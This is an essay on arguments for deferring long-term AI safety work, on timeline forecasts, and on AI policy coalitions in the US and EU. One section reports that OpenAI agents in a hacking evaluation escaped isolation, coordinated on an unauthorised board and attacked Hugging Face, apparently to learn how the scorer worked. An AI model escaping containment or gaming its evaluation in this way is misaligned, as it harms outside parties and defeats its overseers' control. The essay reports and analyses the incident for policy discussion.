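Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known statement of the remoteness argument. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he compared worrying about evil superintelligence with worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has landed. He thought policymakers were already misallocating resources to "a phantom" while AI was about to put people out of work. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his view that sentient AI, if it came at all, might take hundreds or thousands of years.

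His argument depends on two premises: that dangerous AI is far off, and that nobody needs to work now on a distant danger. Most of the public debate has been about the first premise, but the second is weaker.

In 2016, Oren Etzioni asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that he had never asked researchers whether they saw AI as a threat. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" and was worried. In a survey of the most cited AI researchers, which Bostrom had used, more than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. Dafoe and Russell wrote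 that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

The exchange distinguishes how important a problem is from how soon it will arrive. Russell (2019) linked the two in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, explaining that the right time to start work depends on both when a problem will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to work on it. He also thought Ng had the wrong analogy, because companies are already spending heavily to build more capable AI. He compared this to planning to move everyone to Mars without asking what they will breathe.

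Inverse reported that Etzioni found worry about distant dangers reasonable over a period of 50 or 100 years or more. In 2020 he gave a better defence of waiting, in an article that *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces in full. He named four "canaries", advances that would warn of human-level AI: a program that formulates its own learning problems, a car that drives as well as a person, an AI doctor, and a machine that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. After any one of these advances, he expected there would still be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross.

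Etzioni's proposal improves on the Mars comparison because it sets a point at which to stop waiting. *Response to Oren Etzioni* objects that the advances he picked would come too shortly before human-level AI to leave ample time. Waiting for them would be like funding a public health agency only after a local epidemic has begun. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a more systematic way to choose early warning signs, but even a well-chosen sign is of little use unless someone has decided in advance how to respond to it.

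At least one of Etzioni's canaries has since died. In 2020 he told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy was too large for his carry-on bag and asked what he should do, and Alexa had no answer. Current chatbots answer such questions easily and can discuss almost any subject at length. Etzioni endorsed the Mars comparison only until the canaries started dying, so by his own test it no longer holds, though his prediction of ample time may still come true.

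In February 2026, Ng still put human-level AI "many decades away", according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. He meant a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, including learning to drive a truck. That is a demanding standard, and a much less general system could still be dangerous.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 is the best evidence so far against the idea that there is nothing yet to work on. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

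METR investigated independently. OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents in a test of their hacking skills. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI believed they were isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

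The systems that people need to contain already exist, so researchers who work on isolating or monitoring agents no longer have to imagine them. These systems escaped from a test, coordinated in large numbers and harmed a company unconnected to the test. Their developer did not trace the attack to them until a week after it ended.

The incident is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. OpenAI had set the agents hacking tasks, so their readiness to hack is less surprising than it would be in an office assistant. They could have acted as METR describes without any lasting aim beyond the evaluation. OpenAI was able to act against them once it found out. We also can't infer from a single case how often such incidents happen or when AI will match people at most work. Ng could, without contradiction, call it a serious security failure and still expect human-level AI to take decades.

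The incident did prompt some politicians to act. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes Representative Ted Lieu, who cited the incident when he and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Etzioni predicted roughly this sequence, a warning followed by work on an off-switch. But the steps that follow a bill's introduction can take years.

### How long a law takes

The EU AI Act, Europe's general law on AI, provides a rough measure of how many. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, about 5.3 years later. To have a law that slow in force by a given date, legislators would have to propose it by:

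latest start = forecast date − 5.3 years

Two sets of 2026 forecasts give very different answers. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimate when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost.

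| Forecast | Event | Date | Latest start for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, median | Automated coder | mid-2028 | early 2023 |
| Lifland, median | Automated coder | mid-2030 | early 2025 |
| Expert panel, 25% chance | AGI | 2039 | about 2034 |
| Expert panel, median | AGI | 2050 | about 2045 |

If Kokotajlo or Lifland is right, it is already too late to start a law that would take as long as the European one, but legislators could wait nearly two decades to start if the panel's median is right.

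The forecasts in the top and bottom rows are 22 years apart partly because they are for different events. An automated coder could arrive well before a system that also outperforms lawyers and accountants. Neither event is itself a catastrophe, though an automated coder might speed up AI research and bring more dangerous systems sooner.

A median is also a poor deadline, because anyone who prepares for that date has about an even chance of being late. The panel gave its dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the panel's probabilities by that 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and people buy insurance against much less likely events.

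The early dates are fragile. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later forecast from the same project, includes a simple calculation. Kokotajlo's median guess is that AI now makes programmers at AI companies work twice as fast, that the speed-up beyond 1 doubles every five months, and that a factor of 20 would amount to an automated coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

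If the present factor is only 1.2, the high end of what one METR study measured, the same calculation gives about 33 months. Starting from a factor of two, the doubling time would have to be about 15 months for the wait to be as long as the European law took. The forecasts also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, so if a government slowed AI down, the predicted dates would be wrong, but that wouldn't show that the reasoning behind them was mistaken. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises an earlier version of the project's model because changing a single parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

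Nobody else has a reliable date to offer. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and found none especially trustworthy. Even some sceptics don't claim that there is much time. Yann LeCun said at a summit in February 2026 that human-level AI was still years away, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026), but the European law also took years.

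The process doesn't always take five years. California's SB 53 became law in 2025, only a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. The European proposal of 2021 did not contain rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, so those rules took less time than the example suggests. They could do this because a bill already existed, which suggests that early work can be useful even when it is first aimed at the wrong systems.

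### When present work may not fit future systems

Prunkl and Whittlestone quote another of Ng's reasons for not worrying: nobody has set foot on Mars, so "how can we productively worry about this problem now?" This argument is about whether work is feasible, so it could hold even if dangerous AI were only ten years away. It assumes that future systems will differ from today's in ways nobody can foresee, and that useful safety work depends on those differences.

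The philosopher Toby Ord thinks existential risks are extremely important, yet he has carefully defended this kind of waiting. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he calls the problem nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade working to make AI safer, then learn that a different part of AI was the critical one, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. They could have achieved more by waiting until the danger was close enough to see clearly. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

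His reply is that other kinds of work lose value if people delay them:

- *Course setting*: finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction helps more if there is more time left to change.
- *Self-improvement*: a researcher who trains early, or an organisation that fixes its management early, has longer to benefit.
- *Growth*: an hour spent recruiting people early on could yield a hundred hours of work later, because recruits bring in others.
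- *Serial depth*: some research has to happen in stages, and adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, since he didn't know how many years ahead such research has to begin. He was more confident that people should start by building things they can redirect, such as money, skills and political influence, and leave most of the specialist research until later. He made exceptions for early technical work that helps establish whether a risk is credible or persuades other academics to take it seriously. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* arguably persuaded other academics to take AI risk seriously in 2016.

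This advice depended on the time available. Ord assumed 25 to 35 years, citing a survey in which the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040 among experts and 2050 among a group of leading researchers. His division of labour would hardly change for someone who accepts the panel's median of 2050, which leaves 24 years, but it reverses for someone who expects an automated coder in 2028 and dangerous systems soon after. Money invested at a real return of 3% more than doubles in 26 years but grows by only 6% in two, and by then specialist research is no longer early.

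In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends taking this uncertainty seriously rather than waiting for it to go away. He envisions a portfolio of work spread across many people, so that some can prepare for AI that arrives within a few years while others train students whose work will be useful only if AI takes twenty years.

A defender of waiting can answer that institutions built early may also take the wrong shape. Ord himself warns that fast growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. But some choices can't wait for clearer information. One commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni* observes that several lines of research might lead to human-level AI, and that learning which is easiest to make safe helps only if it happens long before anyone reaches that level.

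The record since 2016 suggests that descriptions of problems stay relevant longer than the systems people had in mind when writing them. In 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues illustrated reward hacking with a cleaning robot. Ten years later, language-model agents attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how a scorer worked. The researchers had foreseen this kind of failure without foreseeing the kind of system involved. This supports delaying work on detailed solutions, but not delaying the study of what could go wrong.

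### The claims of people harmed now

Etzioni also objected on moral grounds. He wrote that, without empirical warning signs, talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from problems such as job losses and discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. Spelled out, the argument is that AI is already harming identifiable people, that we owe them help before we help people who may never be harmed, and that there isn't enough help for both.

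Some who argue this way think the future victims are imaginary. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström accepts that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere. But he thinks she is wrong, and that critics who want safety researchers to stop should explain where the arguments for the risk fail. On this reading, the moral objection depends on an estimate of the danger.

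A person can also accept that the danger is real and still believe that certain harm to a known person matters more than possible harm to somebody unknown. The best reply is that the people harmed now and the people at risk later are largely the same. A 30-year-old applicant whom a hiring tool rejects today will be 54 in 2050, the panel's median date for AGI.

Defenders of present victims can fairly reply that if the reason for long-term work is the welfare of people now alive, its supporters can no longer claim that it outweighs everything else by a factor of billions. Even the appeal to future generations may not justify that claim. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that believing in a high risk of extinction tends to weaken the case for reducing it.

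The simplest case shows why. Let *v* be the value of each century that humanity survives and *r* the chance of extinction in each century, which stays constant. Surviving the present century is then worth *v*/*r* in expectation, counting this century and all later ones. If a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, it adds:

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Cutting the risk by a given proportion adds the same value whether the risk is high or low. Suppose *r* is 20% and a project cuts it by a tenth, to 18%. Surviving is worth five centuries, so the project adds 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If *r* is 1%, surviving is worth a hundred centuries, and the same proportional cut adds 0.1% of a hundred centuries, also a tenth of a century. When the risk is higher, the project raises the chance of survival more, but the future it protects will probably be shorter.

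The conclusion changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century gives humanity an expected thousand more, and the same project adds 20 centuries instead of a tenth of one. So whether future generations outweigh present victims depends on how much safer the coming centuries will be than this one, and nobody has good evidence on that.

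A tenth of a century of human life is still an enormous benefit, so Thorstad's argument doesn't justify dropping long-term work. But supporters of that work have to compare its costs and chances of success with those of other causes. Giving present victims priority also wouldn't mean that any particular person should stop long-term work. An applicant who lost a job because of a biased tool gains nothing if an interpretability researcher stops working until the tool is fixed.

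### Easy cases first

An engineer might recommend putting off long-term work for a more practical reason. A biased hiring tool and an agent that deceives its owners are both systems that don't do what people want. The hiring tool is simpler, so anyone who can't fix it won't be able to fix the agent. On this view, researchers should solve narrow problems first and build on the solutions.

*New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to this. It notes that companies will have to solve limited versions of AI safety before they can put fully self-driving cars and AI doctors into practical use. The deferral argument depends on those solutions scaling up to more general systems, and the post treats whether they would as a separate question.

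Much of the evidence on whether work on present problems helps with long-term ones is discouraging. Training on human feedback improved what GPT-3.5 said about African Americans but left its prejudice against their dialect almost unchanged, so correcting one fault may not fix even a closely related one. A model with hidden aims also poses problems that a biased classifier doesn't, such as recognising when it is being tested, and years of work on classifiers would give researchers little practice with them.

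Some narrow problems also aren't easy in the sense the argument requires. The dispute over COMPAS was about which standard of fairness to use, and better engineering can't settle that question. If researchers put off long-term work until people agreed on an answer, they might never do it.

The engineer can answer that experience matters even when solutions don't carry over. Karvonen and Marks could properly test their edits to a model's activations because they already knew how to measure racial bias. New York learned from hiring software, with relatively little at stake, what happens when companies decide for themselves whether an audit law covers them. This is a good reason to do narrow work early and learn from it, but not to do only narrow work. If long-term safety needs a sequence of steps beginning with bias, then by Ord's point about serial depth, a longer sequence is a reason to start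 sooner.

### Present harms that could raise later risk

All four arguments for deferral treat present and long-term problems as separate. Several researchers think the two are connected, because present harms could make a later catastrophe more likely.

Ben Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that AI could be an existential risk factor without reaching human-level intelligence. A risk factor makes other dangers worse. For example, recommendation systems that spread falsehoods wouldn't start a pandemic, but they could stop a country from responding to one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen traced such risks mainly to AI's effects on information and on the balance of power between states, companies and citizens.

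Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system takes control. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up and interact. They gradually weaken society until an event it would once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

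*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could slowly lose influence without a collapse or an AI rebellion. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies could more easily ignore its voters. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, since a company that refuses to automate loses business to those that do.

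If any of these accounts is right, some work on present harms is also long-term work, and it makes little sense to ask which should come first. But the accounts offer plausible mechanisms for what could happen, and nobody has measured how much a given present harm adds to the chance of catastrophe. They also fit some harms, such as mass surveillance and the concentration of power, much better than others. A biased hiring tool at one company may have almost no effect on whether civilisation survives, but it may still be a serious injustice, and its victims shouldn't have to show a link to catastrophe before anyone helps them.

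Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. After a method is invented, companies still have to build products and reorganise their work around them. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to have time to adapt. They also think familiar measures such as monitoring, security and fail-safes can keep AI under control without first solving alignment for a superintelligence.

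They think discrimination, inequality and the erosion of trust matter more than a machine takeover. They don't recommend complacency, but they would rather make society resilient to many possible failures than adopt drastic policies to prevent one speculative one. Restricting powerful models to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave everyone more exposed if those companies failed. This reasoning supports deferring or rejecting certain policies, but still allows for plenty of research on control.

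The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence for both sides. OpenAI's isolation of its agents was a familiar security measure and it failed, which is a problem for anyone who relies on such measures. The response was fairly normal and included a public disclosure, an outside investigation and a proposed law. The deeper disagreement is over whether slow change is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor count on institutions to adapt as AI spreads, while Kulveit and colleagues expect the same institutions to depend less on people. A slow spread of AI helps only if people keep enough influence to use the time.

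### Why present harms shouldn't wait either

Few people openly defend the reverse of the deferral argument, that work on bias should wait because the long-term danger is so great. Häggström looked for safety researchers who wanted AI ethicists to step back and found little beyond the occasional snide remark. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who considers being replaced by smarter machines a more serious threat than discrimination but says discrimination is happening now and people need to confront it urgently.

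Hinton's two judgements are consistent, because ranking one threat above another doesn't determine which to work on first. Ord's main reason for delay doesn't apply to present harms. The researchers who studied the health algorithm could see exactly what was wrong with it, and waiting ten years would not have given them a clearer view. Meanwhile, sick patients would have kept missing extra care, and nobody could have made up for that later.

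Forecasts of an early AI catastrophe do little to weaken the case for working on present problems. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 30%, which is very high. That still leaves a 70% chance that people will spend the following decades living with whatever courts, hospitals and employers have built in the meantime. Asking a discrimination lawyer to stop her work would also gain little, because she is unlikely to be much use in searching a model for hidden aims.

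## Which rules serve both agendas, and which serve only one?

A legislator who wants to pursue both agendas now must still choose which rules to write into law. Protecting employees who report wrongdoing could help both people who fear discrimination and people who fear losing control of AI. Other rules help only one group, and some help one while harming the other.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

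In 2021 the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two communities cooperate through incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a concrete policy but disagree about the reasons for it. The term comes from constitutional law, where the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used it for cases in which judges agree on a ruling but not on the theory behind it. In the same way, governments with incompatible philosophies could all endorse the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

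Such an agreement makes sense when people can't expect to settle their deeper disagreement soon and a practical problem needs attention before then. Stix and Maas admit that they are assuming both conditions hold for AI, and that others may dispute the urgency.

They argue that experts should cooperate because divided experts lose influence. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between two scientists, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, reduced nanotechnology to a caricature. Scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1950s and 1960s kept to shared policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting it. These cases suggest that unity helps, but both superpowers also had to want the treaty, so it's hard to say how much unity contributed.

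Stix and Maas suggest four areas where the communities could agree:

- *Publishing research that others could misuse.* One side worries about fraud and the abuse of vulnerable people, the other about the open development of very advanced systems.
- *Military AI.* Activists and lawyers from both sides had already campaigned together for regulation.
- *Disinformation.* Both sides need a public that can tell what is true, whether to protect elections now or to make good decisions about powerful AI later.
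- *Manipulation and surveillance.* One side objects to companies and governments steering people's behaviour today. The other fears that whoever controls the technology could fix their own values in place for good.

Algorithmic bias in hiring or lending isn't on the list, although it is probably the best-known concern of AI ethics.

Stix and Maas also describe three weaknesses of such agreements. An agreement may be brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons don't know when those reasons will lead them to disagree. It may end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. And people may agree only on a vague principle, such as "developers should act responsibly", which hides their differences without changing what any developer does. They recommend tying agreements to specific policies, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

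### The fight over state AI laws

American groups got a chance to try this in 2025. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. This is a form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband funding.

More than 140 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Congress. They included Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which study AI's present harms, as well as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaign for rules on frontier models. The letter's reasons ranged from biased health care decisions to cyber-attacks and biological weapons. In a second letter in June, Demand Progress and its allies said they would disagree about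 other parts of the bill, but "when it comes to this provision, we are united". By the end of June the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 call for a pause, had joined the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, in opposing a revised version.

A handful of Republicans had other objections to the ban, arguing that it would allow deepfakes to spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Microsoft and Meta had made the ban a top priority, according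 to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on enforcing state AI laws, with only Thom Tillis voting no. The margin overstates senators' opposition to the ban. A compromise that would have cut it to five years had just collapsed, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, so even Ted Cruz, who had helped write the compromise, voted to remove the ban.

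So many reasons were involved that we can't tell how much the joint letters mattered. They do show that groups with very different fears could support the same specific demand. But the demand was easy to share because the signatories only had to reject something, not write a rule together or decide which harms it should cover.

### When Congress offered a trade

Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn, this time through a defence bill. More than 250 organisations objected, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), and Congress dropped the plan. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that neither this order nor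 the White House's later legislative framework is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the president has no power to cancel state laws.

The case for one national rulebook is reasonable, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), from a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity, called for a temporary, predictable standard while Congress worked on a permanent one. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, warned that states might define AI products differently, which would be especially costly for small businesses, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). CCIA's economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for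 One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, though they could still have regulated how people use it.

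Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) rejected the trade, arguing that development and use can't be regulated separately. A company that has to stop its model from explaining how to build a bioweapon must change how it trains the model, and a company that has to stop its algorithm from denying loans on the basis of race must do the same. A ban on regulating development could therefore weaken both kinds of rule, even if courts eventually read it narrowly, because a state with a small budget might not risk a lawsuit.

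The AI Now Institute and Data & Society signed this letter. Encode and ARI, which had signed in 2025, did not, but that doesn't mean they supported the bill. The split wasn't strictly between the two fields, since the Alliance for Secure AI, which is concerned with advanced systems, also signed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that another safety group thought the draft did too little about dangerous AI.

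Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The only new duties it would bar states from imposing on developers concern transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reports. Encode's general counsel called it "meaningfully better" in *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more reserved. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that had objected to the June draft, came to support the narrower clause because states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

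This looks like the brittleness that Stix and Maas predicted. In 2025 Congress offered neither side anything in return for pre-emption, so both could refuse it. In 2026 it offered safety groups audits and incident reports but included little on discrimination, so groups with different priorities valued the offer differently.

The coalition may yet recover. On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed "floor pre-emption", which would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones alone. The June letter also included a request for a federal floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes. But Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Somebody would still have to decide which laws are more protective, which may be hard when one requires faster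 incident reports and another better audits.

In PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the National Governors Association asks the federal government to handle national and international risks and to leave states room to govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee. This would roughly give long-term safety to Congress and AI ethics to the states. A person's protection from a biased tool would then depend on where they live.

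### One European law in two parts

The European Union's AI Act covers both agendas. One part deals with high-risk uses, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or policing. Companies that make such systems must check their data for bias, keep records and design the systems so that a person can oversee them. Public bodies and some companies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it.

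The other part covers general-purpose models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The two parts support each other in at least one way, because developers of general-purpose models must give technical information to companies that build products on those models. A maker of hiring software may need that information to check its own product.

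The Act counts harm to fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk, so its second part could cover large-scale discrimination by a frontier model. The code of practice of July 2025, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply, is narrower in practice. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An appendix mentions discrimination as an example of other risks they should consider, though an early draft had put large-scale discrimination on the main list.

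Under the final code, a developer decides whether its model's biases are serious enough to count. New York employers had similar discretion over whether the bias audit law applied to them, and few published audits.

There is a good argument for regulating bias in the hiring tool rather than in the underlying model. The bias in a model's decisions can depend heavily on how a customer uses it, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added an employer's details to their hiring prompts. A regulator who tested only the model on its own could miss most of the bias.

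But that works only if the duties for hiring tools apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, delayed the main high-risk duties, including those for hiring tools, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the duties for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began in August 2026 as planned. For 16 months, the Commission can therefore penalise a developer that neglects the risk of losing control of its model, while no authority can enforce the Act's bias checks on hiring software. Older laws against discrimination still apply, though, and the Omnibus added protection against another present harm by banning AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026.

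### Colorado, California and New York

American states have had a similar experience with separate laws. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the closest American counterpart to Europe's high-risk rules. The Leadership Conference's *Opposing Ban on State and Local AI Laws* warned that a federal ban proposed in 2025 would make the act unenforceable. The ban failed, but the legislature postponed the act to June 2026. In May of that year, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, the governor signed a replacement based on notices. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

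| | Colorado, 2024 version | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Developers and users of AI for decisions on jobs, loans, housing and the like | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties for the largest | Large frontier developers |
| Harm it addresses | Discrimination | Catastrophes, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Catastrophes |
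| Main duties | Take reasonable care, assess impacts, inform people and let them appeal | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |
| Position in December 2026 | Replaced before it took effect | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In both Europe and the United States, rules on catastrophic risk have held up better than broad rules on discrimination. The number of companies affected explains this more simply than the idea that politicians care more about the distant danger. Colorado's law covered employers, banks, landlords and hospitals across the state, while California's covers a handful of developers. California's law also requires less, because developers write the frameworks they have to follow. The pattern has exceptions, such as Connecticut, whose governor signed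 a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

A frontier law can't replace a discrimination law, because its definitions exclude most discrimination. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office adds that the model must have helped with a weapon, committed the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Even if the health algorithm that passed over sick Black patients had led to 1,000 early deaths across many hospitals, it wouldn't have met the definition, because it did none of those things and no single incident would have killed 50 people.

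These definitions can also exclude incidents that safety researchers care about. Under California's law, loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without physically hurting anyone, so that part of the definition wouldn't cover the attack. The federal bill's summary lists loss of control without requiring an injury, which is better for learning from near misses.

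### Safeguards that work against each other

Even a well-drafted rule can set the two agendas against each other, because a safeguard against one harm may cause another.

Developers train filters for toxic text on examples that people have labelled as toxic. These often contain words for minority groups or phrases from African American English, so the filter may learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues found that methods for making a language model less toxic also made it worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities.

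An average error rate can hide this. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages in standardised English and 6% in African American English, and that 5% of harmless messages are in the dialect. The overall rate is:

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 6% = 2.2%

A company that reports 2.2% is being accurate, but its filter silences one group three times as often as the other. A rule that requires filters could reduce this conflict by also making companies report the error rate for each group, as a good model card does.

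Robustness can conflict with privacy. Adversarial training helps a model resist inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool it, by training it to give the right answer on each training example and on small variations of it. The model may then behave differently on examples it has seen, so an attacker can work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained on a cancer clinic's records, that alone reveals a diagnosis. Song, Shokri and Mittal found in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) that adversarial training could increase the attacker's advantage over guessing by up to 4.5 times. They tested image classifiers, so the effect on today's language models could be different.

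Open weights help researchers in both fields. Karvonen and Marks needed the weights to remove race from a model's internal activations. But a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, or stop them from training away its safeguards. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that limits on release burden companies and the public rather than the few people who would misuse a model. They consider such limits more extraordinary when less restrictive measures could deal with the risk. Their argument is strong for fraud, which banks can learn to detect, but weaker for a weapon that would take years to defend against.

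The last conflict is over who gets to stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary judged well, this could prevent a disaster, but a government could also use the power to punish a company it disliked. To limit the power, the bill would make a provisional order expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and would let a company go to court.

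The government may intervene even without such a power. LawAI, a legal research institute, complained that the government had already improvised a heavy-handed response to one company, using legally doubtful powers without due process. A limited power written into law could be safer than improvisation. People in both fields worry about concentrated power. Anyone who fears a takeover by AI also has reason to fear one by the few people who control it, so this isn't really a dispute between ethics and safety.

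### A coalition for resilience

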